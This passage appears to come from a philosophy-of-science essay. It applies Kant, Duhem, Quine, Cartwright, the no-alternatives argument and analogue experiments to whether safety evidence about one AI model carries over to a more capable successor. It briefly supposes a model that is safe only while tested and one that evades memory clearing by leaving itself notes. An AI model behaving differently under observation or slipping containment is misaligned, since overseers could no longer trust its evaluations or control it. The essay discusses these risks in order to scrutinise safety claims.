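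Kant notes that we cannot tell a comet's parabola from a long enough ellipse by observation. For example, a comet might have an elliptical orbit with an eccentricity of 0.999 and a closest distance to the Sun equal to the Earth's distance. Over the half-turn around the Sun centred on its closest approach, its distance from the Sun differs by at most 0.05 per cent from that of a comet on the matching parabola. But the comet on the ellipse will return in about 32,000 years, while the one on the parabola never will. Astronomers who see only the part of the path near the Sun must choose between these predictions on other grounds or leave the question open.

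The search for unity can also lead to testable predictions. In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley treated the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body moving under gravity and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758, which it did. Kant goes further and imagines comets that leave the Sun on hyperbolic paths and travel to other stars, an addition he says experience can never confirm. He was too pessimistic. The claim that such comets exist was unverifiable only until 2019, when astronomers observed Borisov, a comet that had entered the solar system from outside on a hyperbolic path.

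Kant's account reconstructs the discovery more neatly than it happened. Johannes Kepler tried other ovals for the orbit of Mars before he settled on the ellipse. More importantly, continuity alone does not single out the ellipse, since a circle can change by small steps into many other curves. The principle suggested curves to try, but Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's unusually accurate measurements to choose among them.

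### Three readings of the Appendix

Kant insists that ideas of reason are never constitutive, but he also says we must presuppose the unity of nature as objectively valid. A few pages later, he calls the principles of that unity mere "maxims" that rest on our interest in a certain kind of knowledge. He describes their validity as "objective but indeterminate". Kemp Smith, who translated the *Critique of Pure Reason*, called the passage "extremely self-contradictory".

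Most commentators defend Kant by playing down his stronger statements. On this heuristic reading, the principles are useful assumptions for doing science, and Kant overstated their importance when he called them transcendental. Paul Guyer and Philip Kitcher, among others, read him this way, and Rachel Zuckert describes the principles as "optimistic placeholders". The reading fits the examples from chemistry and astronomy well, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about empirical truth, which seems to concern all our knowledge of the world and not only science.

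Nabeel Hamid, in *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition* (2023), takes the stronger statements at face value. On his reading, to have a concept is to know what follows from applying it. Someone who judges that a ring is gold can infer that it is metal and will dissolve in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Those inferences require gold to have a place among wider and narrower kinds. We therefore need the principles of unity to have any empirical concepts, and we rely on them long before we do any science.

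It is still unclear how a merely regulative principle can be a condition of knowledge. Hamid replies that Kant never equates "transcendental" with "constitutive". Even the principle that every event has a cause is regulative in one respect, because it is a rule for seeking an earlier cause and doesn't specify which one we will find. Kant nevertheless counts it among the conditions of experience. This weakens the objection that he contradicts himself by calling a principle both regulative and transcendental.

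Pickering (2011), in *The Idea of the Systematic Unity of Nature as a Transcendental Illusion*, raises a different objection. He argues that Kant's imaginary world without similarities shows only that experience requires some similarity, not that everything must belong to the one complete system we seek under the principle of homogeneity. This seems right, since we could have the concept of gold if gold things were alike and the rest of nature were a mess. Pickering also argues against Ido Geiger, whose interpretation is close to Hamid's, that if concepts got their meaning from their places in a system, we would need the actual system and not just the idea of one.

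The third reading starts from what Kant calls transcendental illusion. The Moon looks larger when it rises, even to an astronomer who knows that it is not. According to Kant, we have a similar illusion about explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* distinguishes two principles that we tend to confuse. One is the instruction to keep looking for the conditions of whatever we know until the series is complete. The other is the claim that the complete series already exists. The instruction is sound, but because of how reason works, it inevitably looks like the claim.

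Grier, in the conclusion of *Kant's Doctrine of Transcendental Illusion* (2001), argues that this illusion explains both the errors of metaphysics and the useful, regulative work of reason. On her reading, we search for unity because nature appears to us as a whole that is already there. Pickering defends a variant of this reading. He points out that where Kant seems to assert the unity of nature, Kant usually says only that we assume or presuppose it. This removes much of the apparent contradiction, but it gives Kant a weaker conclusion than he seems to want, because an unavoidable assumption can still be false.

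Even if Hamid is right that we could not have concepts without presupposing unity, that would not resolve the problem of M and N, because the presupposition does not determine which things belong together. It implies that there are kinds of AI model to be discovered, but not that M and N are of the same kind.

### Nature as if made for us to understand

Kant returned to the problem in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He distinguished determining judgement, in which we apply a general concept we already have to a particular case, from reflecting judgement, in which we have only the case and must find a concept or law for it. Scientists who face something new need reflecting judgement, and the principle that every event has a cause doesn't help them much. Every event could have a cause, and nature could still contain so many unrelated laws that no human being would ever find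 an order in them.

Kant's solution is a principle that nature suits our powers of cognition. We are to judge the particular laws of nature as if some understanding, though not our own, had arranged them so that we could connect them in a system. He says that in doing so we give a law to ourselves, not to nature. He notes that we feel pleased, as if by a lucky accident, when we unite several laws under one. This pleasure would be odd if we already knew that nature had to be unified.

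This is closer to the modest position than some passages in the first *Critique*, but Guyer objects that it still assumes more than we need. As Hamid reports the objection, researchers only need to have no reason to think that nature is chaotic, just as someone looking for keys in the kitchen only needs to think they may be there. Guyer says that assuming nature is orderly turns our need for order into "a self-serving delusion". Hamid accepts that the objection would succeed if Kant were concerned only with whether it makes sense to search. But he thinks the objection doesn't affect the argument about empirical truth, because that argument concerns what makes our concepts usable at all.

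### Lazy reason and perverted reason

Kant warns of two mistakes people make when they treat a regulative principle as constitutive. He names the first, lazy reason, after an ancient argument about fate. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Kant extends the name to any principle that leads people to treat an investigation as finished when it is not. For example, someone who explains the shape of a mountain range by God's wisdom may stop looking for its physical causes.

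Kant calls it perverted reason when people start from the unity they expect and force the facts to fit. He says we should instead look for systematic unity, and believe we have come closer to it only to the extent that we can verify it empirically. For example, an investigator who assumes that every organ has a purpose, and then invents one wherever none is apparent, cannot use those purposes as evidence that nature has a designer.

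Both mistakes are easy to make with safety claims. Suppose a developer believes that models become more honest as they become more capable. Cancelling N's honesty tests because of this belief would be lazy reason. Running the tests but dismissing bad results as flukes because they did not fit the trend would be perverted reason. OpenAI avoided the second mistake when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Kant says that a regulative principle can do no serious harm, because at worst we expect a purpose and find only a mechanical cause. This is true for someone who studies mountains, but a developer who expects N to resemble M and runs N without safeguards may cause an accident. Kant's assurance covers using the principle to decide what to investigate, but not acting as though the investigation had already succeeded.

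### Stroud's objection

In *Transcendental Arguments* (1968), the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a problem for a whole family of arguments inspired by Kant. A transcendental argument starts from something that a sceptic can hardly deny, such as that we have experience or speak a language. It then tries to show that some disputed claim must be true, because otherwise the undisputed thing would be impossible. Stroud was mainly discussing twentieth-century versions, particularly those of P. F. Strawson, but the same form fits the Appendix:

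1. People can test claims coherently only if nature has systematic unity.
2. People do test claims coherently.
3. Therefore nature has systematic unity.

Stroud's sceptic replies that arguments of this kind support only a weaker first premise, in this case that we can test claims coherently only if we *assume* that nature has systematic unity. It follows that we make this assumption, but not that it is true. Stroud argued that we would need some version of the verification criterion of meaning to infer that the assumption is true from the fact that we make it. But that criterion would let us answer the sceptic directly, so the transcendental argument would be unnecessary.

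The criterion would be even less help to Kant than to Strawson. Kant says experience can never provide an example of complete systematic unity. The claim "nature has complete systematic unity" would therefore be meaningless rather than true under the strong form of the criterion.

Kant had his own way to get from what we must think to what is true in the case of constitutive principles. He held that our understanding partly produces the objects we experience, so whatever we must think about them in order to experience them is also true of them. But in the Appendix he denies that he can give the same kind of proof for the principles of unity, since no object of experience corresponds to an idea. He had therefore already given up most of what this argument would lose to Stroud's objection.

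The natural reply to Stroud is that a regulative principle can guide inquiry without being true. Kant distinguishes between assuming something absolutely, which means claiming that it exists or holds in itself, and assuming it relatively, which means adopting it as a point of view from which to order what we observe. We may have good grounds for assuming something relatively even if we have no right to assume it absolutely. Kant introduces the distinction to explain how scientists may study nature as if a supreme intelligence had designed it without claiming to know that one exists, but it applies equally to unity.

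The reply works only if people stay within what it allows. It allows astronomers who notice an irregularity to look for a hidden cause that would reconcile it with the laws they already have. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's laws still held and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later proposed a planet or a group of smaller bodies closer to the Sun to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding them. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity.

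Le Verrier was right to look for unity in the motions of both Uranus and Mercury, and it was there in both cases, but his extrapolation from the known laws was true only of Uranus. Kant's principle gave him no way to know in advance where the extrapolation would hold. His error about Mercury did little harm because observers who relied on his proposal lost only observing time.

Kant's argument likewise justifies a developer in assuming that some principle connects M's behaviour with N's, and in relying on that assumption when choosing what to measure and which small, well-contained trials to run first. It does not justify the claim that N will be safe because M was. The developer would need evidence for that claim about these two models and what they have in common.

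## Unity and testing in later philosophy of science

Kant thought we must presuppose the unity of nature before we can test anything. Some later philosophers have treated unity as a result that science may eventually establish, and others as an aim of explanation. Nancy Cartwright doubts that nature is unified at all. This disagreement matters for safety claims because it affects how far a theory tested on some systems can support predictions about others.

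### Testing hypotheses in groups

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. To get a prediction O from a theory T, physicists also need auxiliary assumptions A, for example about their instruments and what else could affect the result. If T and A together imply O, and O turns out to be false, then at least one of T and A is false, but logic does not determine which.

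Duhem's best-known example is the theory that light consists of particles. Newton's followers held this theory and deduced that light should travel faster in water than in air. In 1850 the physicist Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many people concluded that light is a wave. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem objected that Foucault had refuted only Newton's system as a whole. A defender of the particle theory could have kept the particles and changed the assumptions about how water acts on them.

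Astronomers faced the same choice over Uranus, and they blamed the assumption that there were no more planets (A) rather than Newton's laws (T). This was reasonable because they had much better evidence for Newton's laws. Suppose they had given T a probability of 95 per cent and A a probability of 70 per cent, independently of each other. Suppose also that the deviation they saw was impossible if T and A were both true, and equally likely in the other three cases. By Bayes's theorem, the probabilities after the failed prediction are

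P(T | not-O) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 0.85

P(A | not-O) = (0.05 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10

The probability of Newton's laws (T) falls by only ten percentage points, while the assumption about the planets (A) loses most of its probability. If the astronomers had started with 60 per cent for T and 90 per cent for A, the same observation would have reduced T to 13 per cent and A only to 78 per cent.

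A developer can protect a general claim in the same way. Let T be "our training method makes models honest" and A be "our honesty tests work", and suppose M fails the tests. The developer can keep T and reject A, but this is reasonable only if it already had better evidence for the method than for the tests, or can show independently what is wrong with the tests, as the astronomers did for their own assumption when they found Neptune.

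The same case illustrates how background theory can support claims nobody has tested. The known planets had followed Newton's laws so closely that Le Verrier could rely on those laws for a planet nobody had knowingly observed. But his success did not support everything he had assumed, because a prediction can succeed even when one of its premises is badly wrong. He had started from a supposed rule about the spacing of the planets, and his final calculation put the new planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while Neptune is only about 30 times as far.

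In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended Duhem's point from physics to all our beliefs. He argues that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". If we walk down Elm Street and see none of the brick houses we expected, we can give up our belief in the houses, or decide that we are on the wrong street or hallucinating. We could keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of the others, and no statement, even one in logic, is immune to revision. In practice we usually make the change that disturbs our other beliefs least.

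The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that a belief isn't reasonable just because logic lets us keep it. The rules of good reasoning exclude many responses to a failed prediction that logic alone permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that these rules belong to the same network of beliefs, so we could revise them too. Even if that's true, it doesn't help the developer much. A regulator who still accepts the old rules of evidence has good reason to reject a safety claim that can be saved only by changing them.

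Quine's network connects our beliefs, but the things those beliefs are about may not be connected in the same way. We might always use our beliefs about M to interpret evidence about N, and still be wrong to do so.

### Principles that make a test possible

Hans Reichenbach had proposed a different successor to Kant's view long before he wrote about induction. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), he distinguished two senses in which Kant called a principle a priori. In the first sense, the principle is true for all time. In the second, it helps to constitute the object of knowledge, so that without it scientists' equations would not be about anything they can measure. Einstein had shown that physicists could abandon Euclidean geometry, which Kant had thought necessary, so Reichenbach gave up the first sense and kept the second.

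Michael Friedman, an American philosopher of science, revived this idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). His main example is Newton's physics, which he divides into the calculus, the laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The last of these gives the force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

To test this law, astronomers have to find out how bodies accelerate. Acceleration is a rate of change at an instant, which they need the calculus to express. They also need to know what to measure it against, since a cup standing still on the table of a braking train is slowing down relative to the ground. The laws of motion pick out suitable frames of reference and connect acceleration with force. Without them, the law of gravitation would not predict anything definite. The laws of motion do not depend on the law of gravitation in the same way, because physicists could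 combine them with a force that weakened with the cube of the distance.

Quine treats the calculus, the laws of motion and the law of gravitation as parts of one network that differ only in how reluctant we are to revise them. Friedman thinks this misses an asymmetry. The calculus and the laws of motion are constitutive principles for Newton's theory because they make it possible to test the law of gravitation. But they are constitutive only within that theory, and physicists can replace them. Einstein's general theory of relativity uses a different geometry and different principles of motion, and its new equations for gravity can be tested only in that framework. Newton's laws remain a good approximation where gravity is weak and speeds are low, so physicists who adopted the new theory could still explain why the old one had worked.

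Friedman's account explains how a principle can be a premise of testing without being certain or permanent. It helps less with extrapolation, because constitutive principles determine what a test would measure, not what the result would be. For example, the developer may define honesty by how often M gives users false answers. N will work for days and write notes to copies of itself, but this definition doesn't cover false notes. Until the developer extends the definition, the claim that N is as honest as M has no settled meaning for much of what N does.

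### Unity as a result or an aim

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam defended the unity of science as an empirical hypothesis. As Breitenbach (2017) summarises their evidence in *Kant on the Ideal Unity of Science*, biologists had explained the development of cells by genes, psychologists were explaining memory by the nervous system, and economists explained markets by the choices of individuals. Oppenheim and Putnam inferred that scientists would eventually be able to reduce every science to physics.

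Other attempts at reduction have failed, and the philosopher John Dupré counts those failures as evidence that nature is disorderly. But he admits they might only mean that most of science is still immature. Oppenheim and Putnam face a similar difficulty because they argue from successful reductions to ones nobody has achieved. So even if unity is a result of science, it is too uncertain to serve as the developer's linking premise.

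Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, treats unification as the aim of explanation. On his view, set out in "Explanatory Unification" (1981), scientists explain the world by deriving as many phenomena as they can from as few patterns of argument as they can. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. A simplified version of his Newtonian example is:

1. The force on [body] is [expression].
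2. Force equals mass times acceleration.
3. Therefore the acceleration of [body] is [expression divided by mass].
4. Therefore the position of [body] at each time is [solution of the equation in step 3].

Physicists can fill in the blanks of a single pattern for a falling stone, a pendulum or a moon. Kitcher also requires a good pattern to be stringent, meaning that it restricts what people can put in the blanks. This excludes "God wants it to happen, and whatever God wants happens", which covers even more cases but would work equally well whatever happened. "Our models are well trained, and well-trained models behave well" would also work whatever happened, if the developer judges whether a model was well trained by whether it behaved well.

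A stringent pattern can carry evidence a long way. Newton knew that the Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as a stone on the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth 60² = 3,600 times more slowly than a falling stone, at 9.8/3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its acceleration can also be calculated from its distance, R, and the time it takes to go round, T:

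4π²R / T² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

The two figures could easily have disagreed, so their agreement supports the theory more than a smaller number of patterns alone would. It also makes experiments with falling stones evidence about the Moon, and observations of the Moon evidence about stones. Wanting a unified theory is no reason to think a particular one is true.

Breitenbach objects that Kitcher's idea of explanation is too narrow. To explain why the River Cam has become dirtier, scientists might combine what chemists know about air pollution with what others know about farming, the climate and sewage treatment. Combining this knowledge gives a good explanation without reducing the number of patterns anyone uses.

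She also argues that philosophers are wrong to group Kant with Kitcher. In her reading, Kant's ideal is that nature as a whole should be comprehensible to us, so that we can see how every part relates to the rest. We can pursue this by deriving facts from general laws, but also by classifying things, drawing analogies and asking what an organ is for, so Kant's unity doesn't require everything to reduce to physics. Unlike Oppenheim and Putnam's hypothesis, it is a regulative ideal that no amount of evidence could establish.

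Breitenbach thinks we need this ideal to treat observations as evidence. If we see the sun warm one stone and then another, we take the second case to bring us closer to a causal law. She argues that we are entitled to do this only if we assume there is a complete, ordered whole to get closer to. This seems too strong, for the reason Pickering gave against Kant's own argument: the two stones could be alike even if much of nature had no order.

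### Cartwright's banknote

Cartwright questions whether any laws hold everywhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she takes up Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown about St Stephen's Square in Vienna by the wind. A metal ball dropped in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force, obeys Newton's second law, F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). The banknote lands where no physicist could have predicted.

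Most physicists would say that the wind also exerts a force, and that F = ma still holds once they include it. They could work backwards from the note's path to the force that would have produced it. But according to Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, Cartwright thinks they would be taking it on faith that this force really existed and that they could in principle derive it from more basic laws. She thinks we are entitled to apply F = ma only where we have a model of the forces involved. Gravity still pulls on the note, but we don't know that any law determines its whole motion.

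Cartwright holds that regular behaviour comes from what she calls nomological machines. *Where do laws of nature come from?*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, defines such a machine as a fixed enough arrangement of parts with stable enough capacities, which behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly in a stable enough environment. We have good evidence for laws inside these machines. Cartwright proposes that if all our successes lie inside a clear boundary, and we have good reason to think the boundary might matter, we should not extrapolate beyond it without a compelling reason.

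The boundary can move as science improves. In 2004 Umberto Pesavento and Jane Wang simulated the forces on a thin plate falling through a still fluid. This is a step towards simulating the banknote's fall, though a soft note in gusty air is much harder.

Hoefer, who defends universal laws, replies that physicists have tested gravity best on planets and stars, far outside any laboratory. He also argues that a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer is much the same as one floating in your living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that both obey the same laws. Lipton adds in *The Reach of the Law* that engineers use physics to build and control extremely complicated systems.

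These successes show that laws also hold outside the laboratory, which Cartwright does not deny. In *Reply*, printed with Hoefer's essay, she argues that a theory's laws stop applying where its concepts no longer describe everything relevant. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and a theory has to represent those influences before it can predict what the atoms do. Planets are easy to predict because so little besides gravity affects them. Nature, she writes, "can – and does – build her own shields". Engineers build shields too, and she says their calculations often draw on direct knowledge of shielding and disturbance rather than on laws.

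This answer makes her view compatible with the successes of engineering and astronomy, but also hard to test. Lipton asks whether physicists would have modelled more of the world if laws had governed all of it. They might have, or the remaining cases might have been too complicated to model. He concludes that neither the successes nor the failures of physics settle the question, and Cartwright agrees that the evidence is not compelling either way. Her rule about boundaries can still be good advice, because it assumes only that we do not know whether our laws hold beyond them.

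### Extrapolating from M to N

Under Cartwright's rule, N is beyond the boundary. All the developer's tests were on M and lasted an hour at most, and there are good reasons to think task length matters. Over several days, small mistakes can accumulate, and N will increasingly respond to its own earlier work. The developer therefore needs new evidence about N, or a compelling reason to think the old evidence still applies.

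On Kitcher's or Hoefer's view, a well-supported theory could provide that reason, as Newton's did for Neptune. To argue this way, the developer would need a theory that predicts a model's behavior from its training and has made risky predictions about many models and task lengths. A curve fitted to earlier models' test scores is much weaker, because it doesn't explain why the scores change and so gives no reason to expect the trend to continue.

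Physicists also know something about how Newton's theory fails. Its prediction for Mercury's orbit was off by only 43 seconds of arc a century, or about a hundredth of a degree, and Einstein's theory implies that the error grows gradually as gravity gets stronger. The developer cannot assume that M's good behaviour would decline so gradually. A model might be reliable for an hour and then, on the second day, make a serious mistake that it had no chance to make in a shorter task.

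Without a good theory, the developer could try to keep N inside the tested boundary, for instance by stopping it after an hour and clearing its memory. This removes one difference between N and M, though N is still the more capable model. It is also hard to do because, as Lipton points out about nomological machines, people have to build the machine in a world they do not fully control. Among other things, the developer would have to make sure that the clock stops N and that N cannot leave itself notes somewhere the developer forgot to clear.

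## Evidence for claims that cannot be tested directly

If the developer cannot keep N within the conditions it has tested, it needs another reason to think N is safe. People in other fields have long needed such reasons, and some of their arguments are much better than others. Physicists make claims about energies that no accelerator can reach, geologists about rock a million years from now, and weapons designers about bombs that their governments do not allow them to detonate.

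### When nobody can find another theory

String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its distinctive predictions at energies far higher than any accelerator can reach. Many physicists trust it anyway, partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and have not found one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory.

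"The No Alternatives Argument" claims that scientists' failure to find rivals to a theory can support that theory even when it cannot be tested directly, because the failure is evidence about how many rivals exist. A search is more likely to fail if there is little to find, so a failed search suggests that there are few rivals. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that scientists have settled on a wrong theory.

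Let T be the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched for a rival without finding one. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, F gives us no further information about T.
2. The difficulty of the problem does not depend on how many rivals exist.
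3. Extra rivals never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra rivals never make T more likely.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both F and T strictly more likely.

These assumptions imply that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search confirms the theory. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

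For example, suppose that few rivals and many rivals are equally likely. T has a probability of 0.8 if there are few and 0.3 if there are many, which makes 0.55 overall. The search fails with probability 0.9 if there are few and 0.3 if there are many. Once it has failed,

P(few | F) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

P(T | F) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675

The probability of the theory has risen from 0.55 to 0.675, although nobody has tested any of its predictions. It can never rise above 0.8 in this way, because the theory may be wrong even if it has few rivals.

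A search can also fail because the problem is too hard. Suppose there is a 0.50 probability that the problem is hard enough to make the search fail with probability 0.95, however many rivals exist. The failed search then raises the probability of T only from 0.55 to 0.60, while it raises the probability that the problem is this hard from 0.50 to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search may support the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for us more than it supports the theory.

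### Where the numbers come from

Critics have also objected that the inputs are as uncertain as the conclusion. Someone who doubts string theory might give "few rivals" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The same failed search then raises their probability of T from 0.35 to 0.425. Both people have become more confident, as the theorem requires, but they now disagree by 0.25 instead of 0.20. Menon, who examines the formal argument in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018), has argued that it provides significant support only if people choose their priors in an implausible way.

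Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept this kind of support. But an empiricist who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the five assumptions, which is difficult without claiming to know that there are infinitely many rivals. The more serious problem is that the support may be very small.

Dawid and colleagues suggest using the record of similar theories to estimate how many rivals a new theory has. If physicists have repeatedly developed theories in a certain way and later tests have supported most of them, those theories probably had few rivals, since otherwise physicists would often have chosen a wrong one. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), a failed search for rivals can provide significant support when combined with such a record. In *Does the No Alternatives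 Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021), Dawid replies to Menon that the priors needed for significant support are plausible in a successful field.

From the 1980s, particle physicists could find no way to account for their data without the Higgs mechanism, so they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, and in 2012 it did. But Dawid and colleagues point out that physicists had little confidence in any specific version of the mechanism, and did not count versions that differed only in the Higgs particle's mass as separate theories. Safety claims often depend on such details. Two accounts of M that differ only in whether it fails once in a thousand uses or once in a billion would count as one theory by this standard.

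Newton's theory of gravity had no serious rival for about two centuries, but it still gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this kind of difficulty the problem of unconceived alternatives, and Magnus (2009) defends its importance in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*. Scientists who treat the lack of rivals as support for a theory may also stop looking for rivals. This would be a mistake because, as *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) points out, a rival can suggest a test of the existing theory that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

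The developer of M cannot use the argument to show that M is safe everywhere, because people have already thought of another explanation for M's clean record, which is that M is safe only when it is being tested.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Other physicists have tested a stand-in for something they could not observe. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation, which nobody has observed. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, much colder than the microwave radiation that fills space.

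In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying moving fluids instead of black holes. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through water, a sound made below the plughole cannot get back up, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a fluid a dumb hole. Sound in it follows equations of the same form as those Hawking used for black holes, so a dumb hole should emit sound the way a black hole emits radiation.

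In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the sonic analogue of Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. He measured correlations between pairs of sound quanta on opposite sides of the point beyond which sound cannot escape, rather than measuring the emitted sound directly. Nobody outside a real black hole could make the equivalent measurement.

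The philosophers Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments, if they succeeded in several different fluids, could confirm that black holes radiate. Put simply, their argument is:

1. The fluid equations describe the fluid adequately.
2. Hawking's equations describe black holes adequately.
3. The two sets of equations have the same form.
4. The fluid emits the predicted sound.
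5. Therefore black holes emit the predicted radiation.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object to the second premise. Hawking's equations imply that black holes radiate, so anyone who assumes the equations are adequate already assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. They accept that the fluid experiments can confirm that anything Hawking's equations describe will radiate. But physicists want to know whether actual black holes radiate, and nobody has checked that the equations apply to them.

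### The Bayesian reply

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume the equations are adequate. It starts from a known weakness in Hawking's calculation, which involves radiation with wavelengths so short that the theories he used probably fail. The calculation for fluids has a similar weakness, because it involves sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules. If physics at these tiny scales makes no significant difference to the radiation in either black holes or fluids, both calculations are more likely to be right.

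Evidence from the fluid can therefore raise the probability of X, a premise shared by the fluid and black holes, and so raise the probability that black holes radiate. The reasoning has the same structure as the no-alternatives argument, with X in place of "few rivals exist". In this analysis, the experiment provides no confirmation without such a shared premise, even though the equations have the same form.

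To see how this works, suppose that X has a probability of 0.6 and that black holes radiate with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. Suppose also that each fluid produces the predicted sound with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the other fluids. The probability that black holes radiate is then:

| Number of different fluids that produce the sound | Probability that black holes radiate |
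|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| Any larger number | Below 0.80 |

Dardashti and colleagues prove that support always levels off in this way. More experiments can make us nearly certain of X, but black holes might not radiate even if X is true. They also prove that physicists learn less about black holes from a fluid whose basic physics they are already sure of, because a successful experiment with that fluid is less surprising.

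Crowther and colleagues reply that the argument still needs the disputed assumption that X makes radiation from black holes more likely, which no experiment on a fluid can test. They compare this to the philosophical dispute over whether anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, even the population of China as a whole. Someone who thinks so could count every conscious human as further evidence, but an opponent will say that observing humans gives no evidence about whether China is conscious.

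They are right that the experiments cannot test this link. But an argument can depend on a premise without begging the question, and every argument from a stand-in depends on one. Such an argument needs separate evidence for its premise, and there is little for X. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argue for it on theoretical grounds, but Crowther and colleagues note that their arguments assume nature has a preferred frame of reference at very small scales, which other experiments have made unlikely.

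Dardashti and colleagues themselves mention a case where the link is much stronger. To learn how well the Earth's core conducts heat, researchers squeeze iron in a diamond press and heat it with a laser until it reaches the pressure and temperature of a planet's core. Nobody has sampled the core, but geologists have good reasons, independent of the press experiments, to think that it is mostly iron. These include the speed at which earthquake waves pass through the Earth and the composition of iron meteorites.

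### Computer models of rock and water

Engineers often use a computer model as the stand-in. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify such a model of a natural system. A groundwater model, for example, divides the rock into blocks that are often metres or kilometres across and needs a figure for how easily water flows through each one. Geologists usually measure this on much smaller pieces of rock. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere might change how the water flows.

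Different models can also fit the same measurements, and a wrong model can fit them because two of its errors cancel out. Modellers sometimes try to guard against this by adjusting the model to fit half of the data and then comparing it with the other half, a step they call verification. But Oreskes and colleagues report that the model usually fits the second half poorly, and the modellers adjust it again. They have then used both halves to fit the model and have no data left to test it.

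Their more general argument, that agreement with data never proves a hypothesis, applies to all science, so it gives no special reason to distrust groundwater models. The models' track record is more worrying. Oreskes and colleagues cite five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models that earlier modellers had declared valid with what happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, some had failed to foresee a change in conditions, and several had used records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

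By Laplace's rule, a sixth model of the same kind would have a one in seven chance of success. Five models are a small sample, but they are direct evidence about whether this kind of extrapolation works.

Oreskes and colleagues still think models are useful for finding out which measurements matter most and for challenging existing beliefs. They accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, but object mainly to calling this verification when public safety is at stake. They suspect that the same limits apply to many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

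### A nuclear-waste repository

Much of their argument concerns Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury highly radioactive waste. The government first required the repository to meet its radiation limits for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected that period as too short, because the National Academy of Sciences had advised covering the time of greatest risk, which could come much later. The final rule of 2008 extended the period to a million years. For the years after the first 10,000, it capped nearby residents' yearly dose at about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources.

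Nobody can run a million-year test, so the Department of Energy built a model of the whole repository and ran it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. It had measured how water moves through the rock and how fast samples of the containers' nickel alloy corroded over several years. It had to assume that the alloy would keep corroding in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years. The rules also required it to assume that people in the distant future would live much as people near the site do now.

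Small errors matter a great deal over such a period. If the alloy corrodes by 10 nanometres a year, a wall 25 millimetres thick lasts 2.5 million years. If it corrodes by 30 nanometres a year, the wall lasts about 830,000 years and fails within the period the rule covers. After five years of testing, the two rates would produce a difference in thickness of 100 nanometres.

One independent check comes from Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits sustained natural nuclear reactions about two billion years ago. Much of the resulting waste, though not all, has moved only a short distance since. This supports the claim that rock can hold such waste for a very long time, but the rock at Oklo is different from the rock in Nevada, and Oklo had no metal containers.

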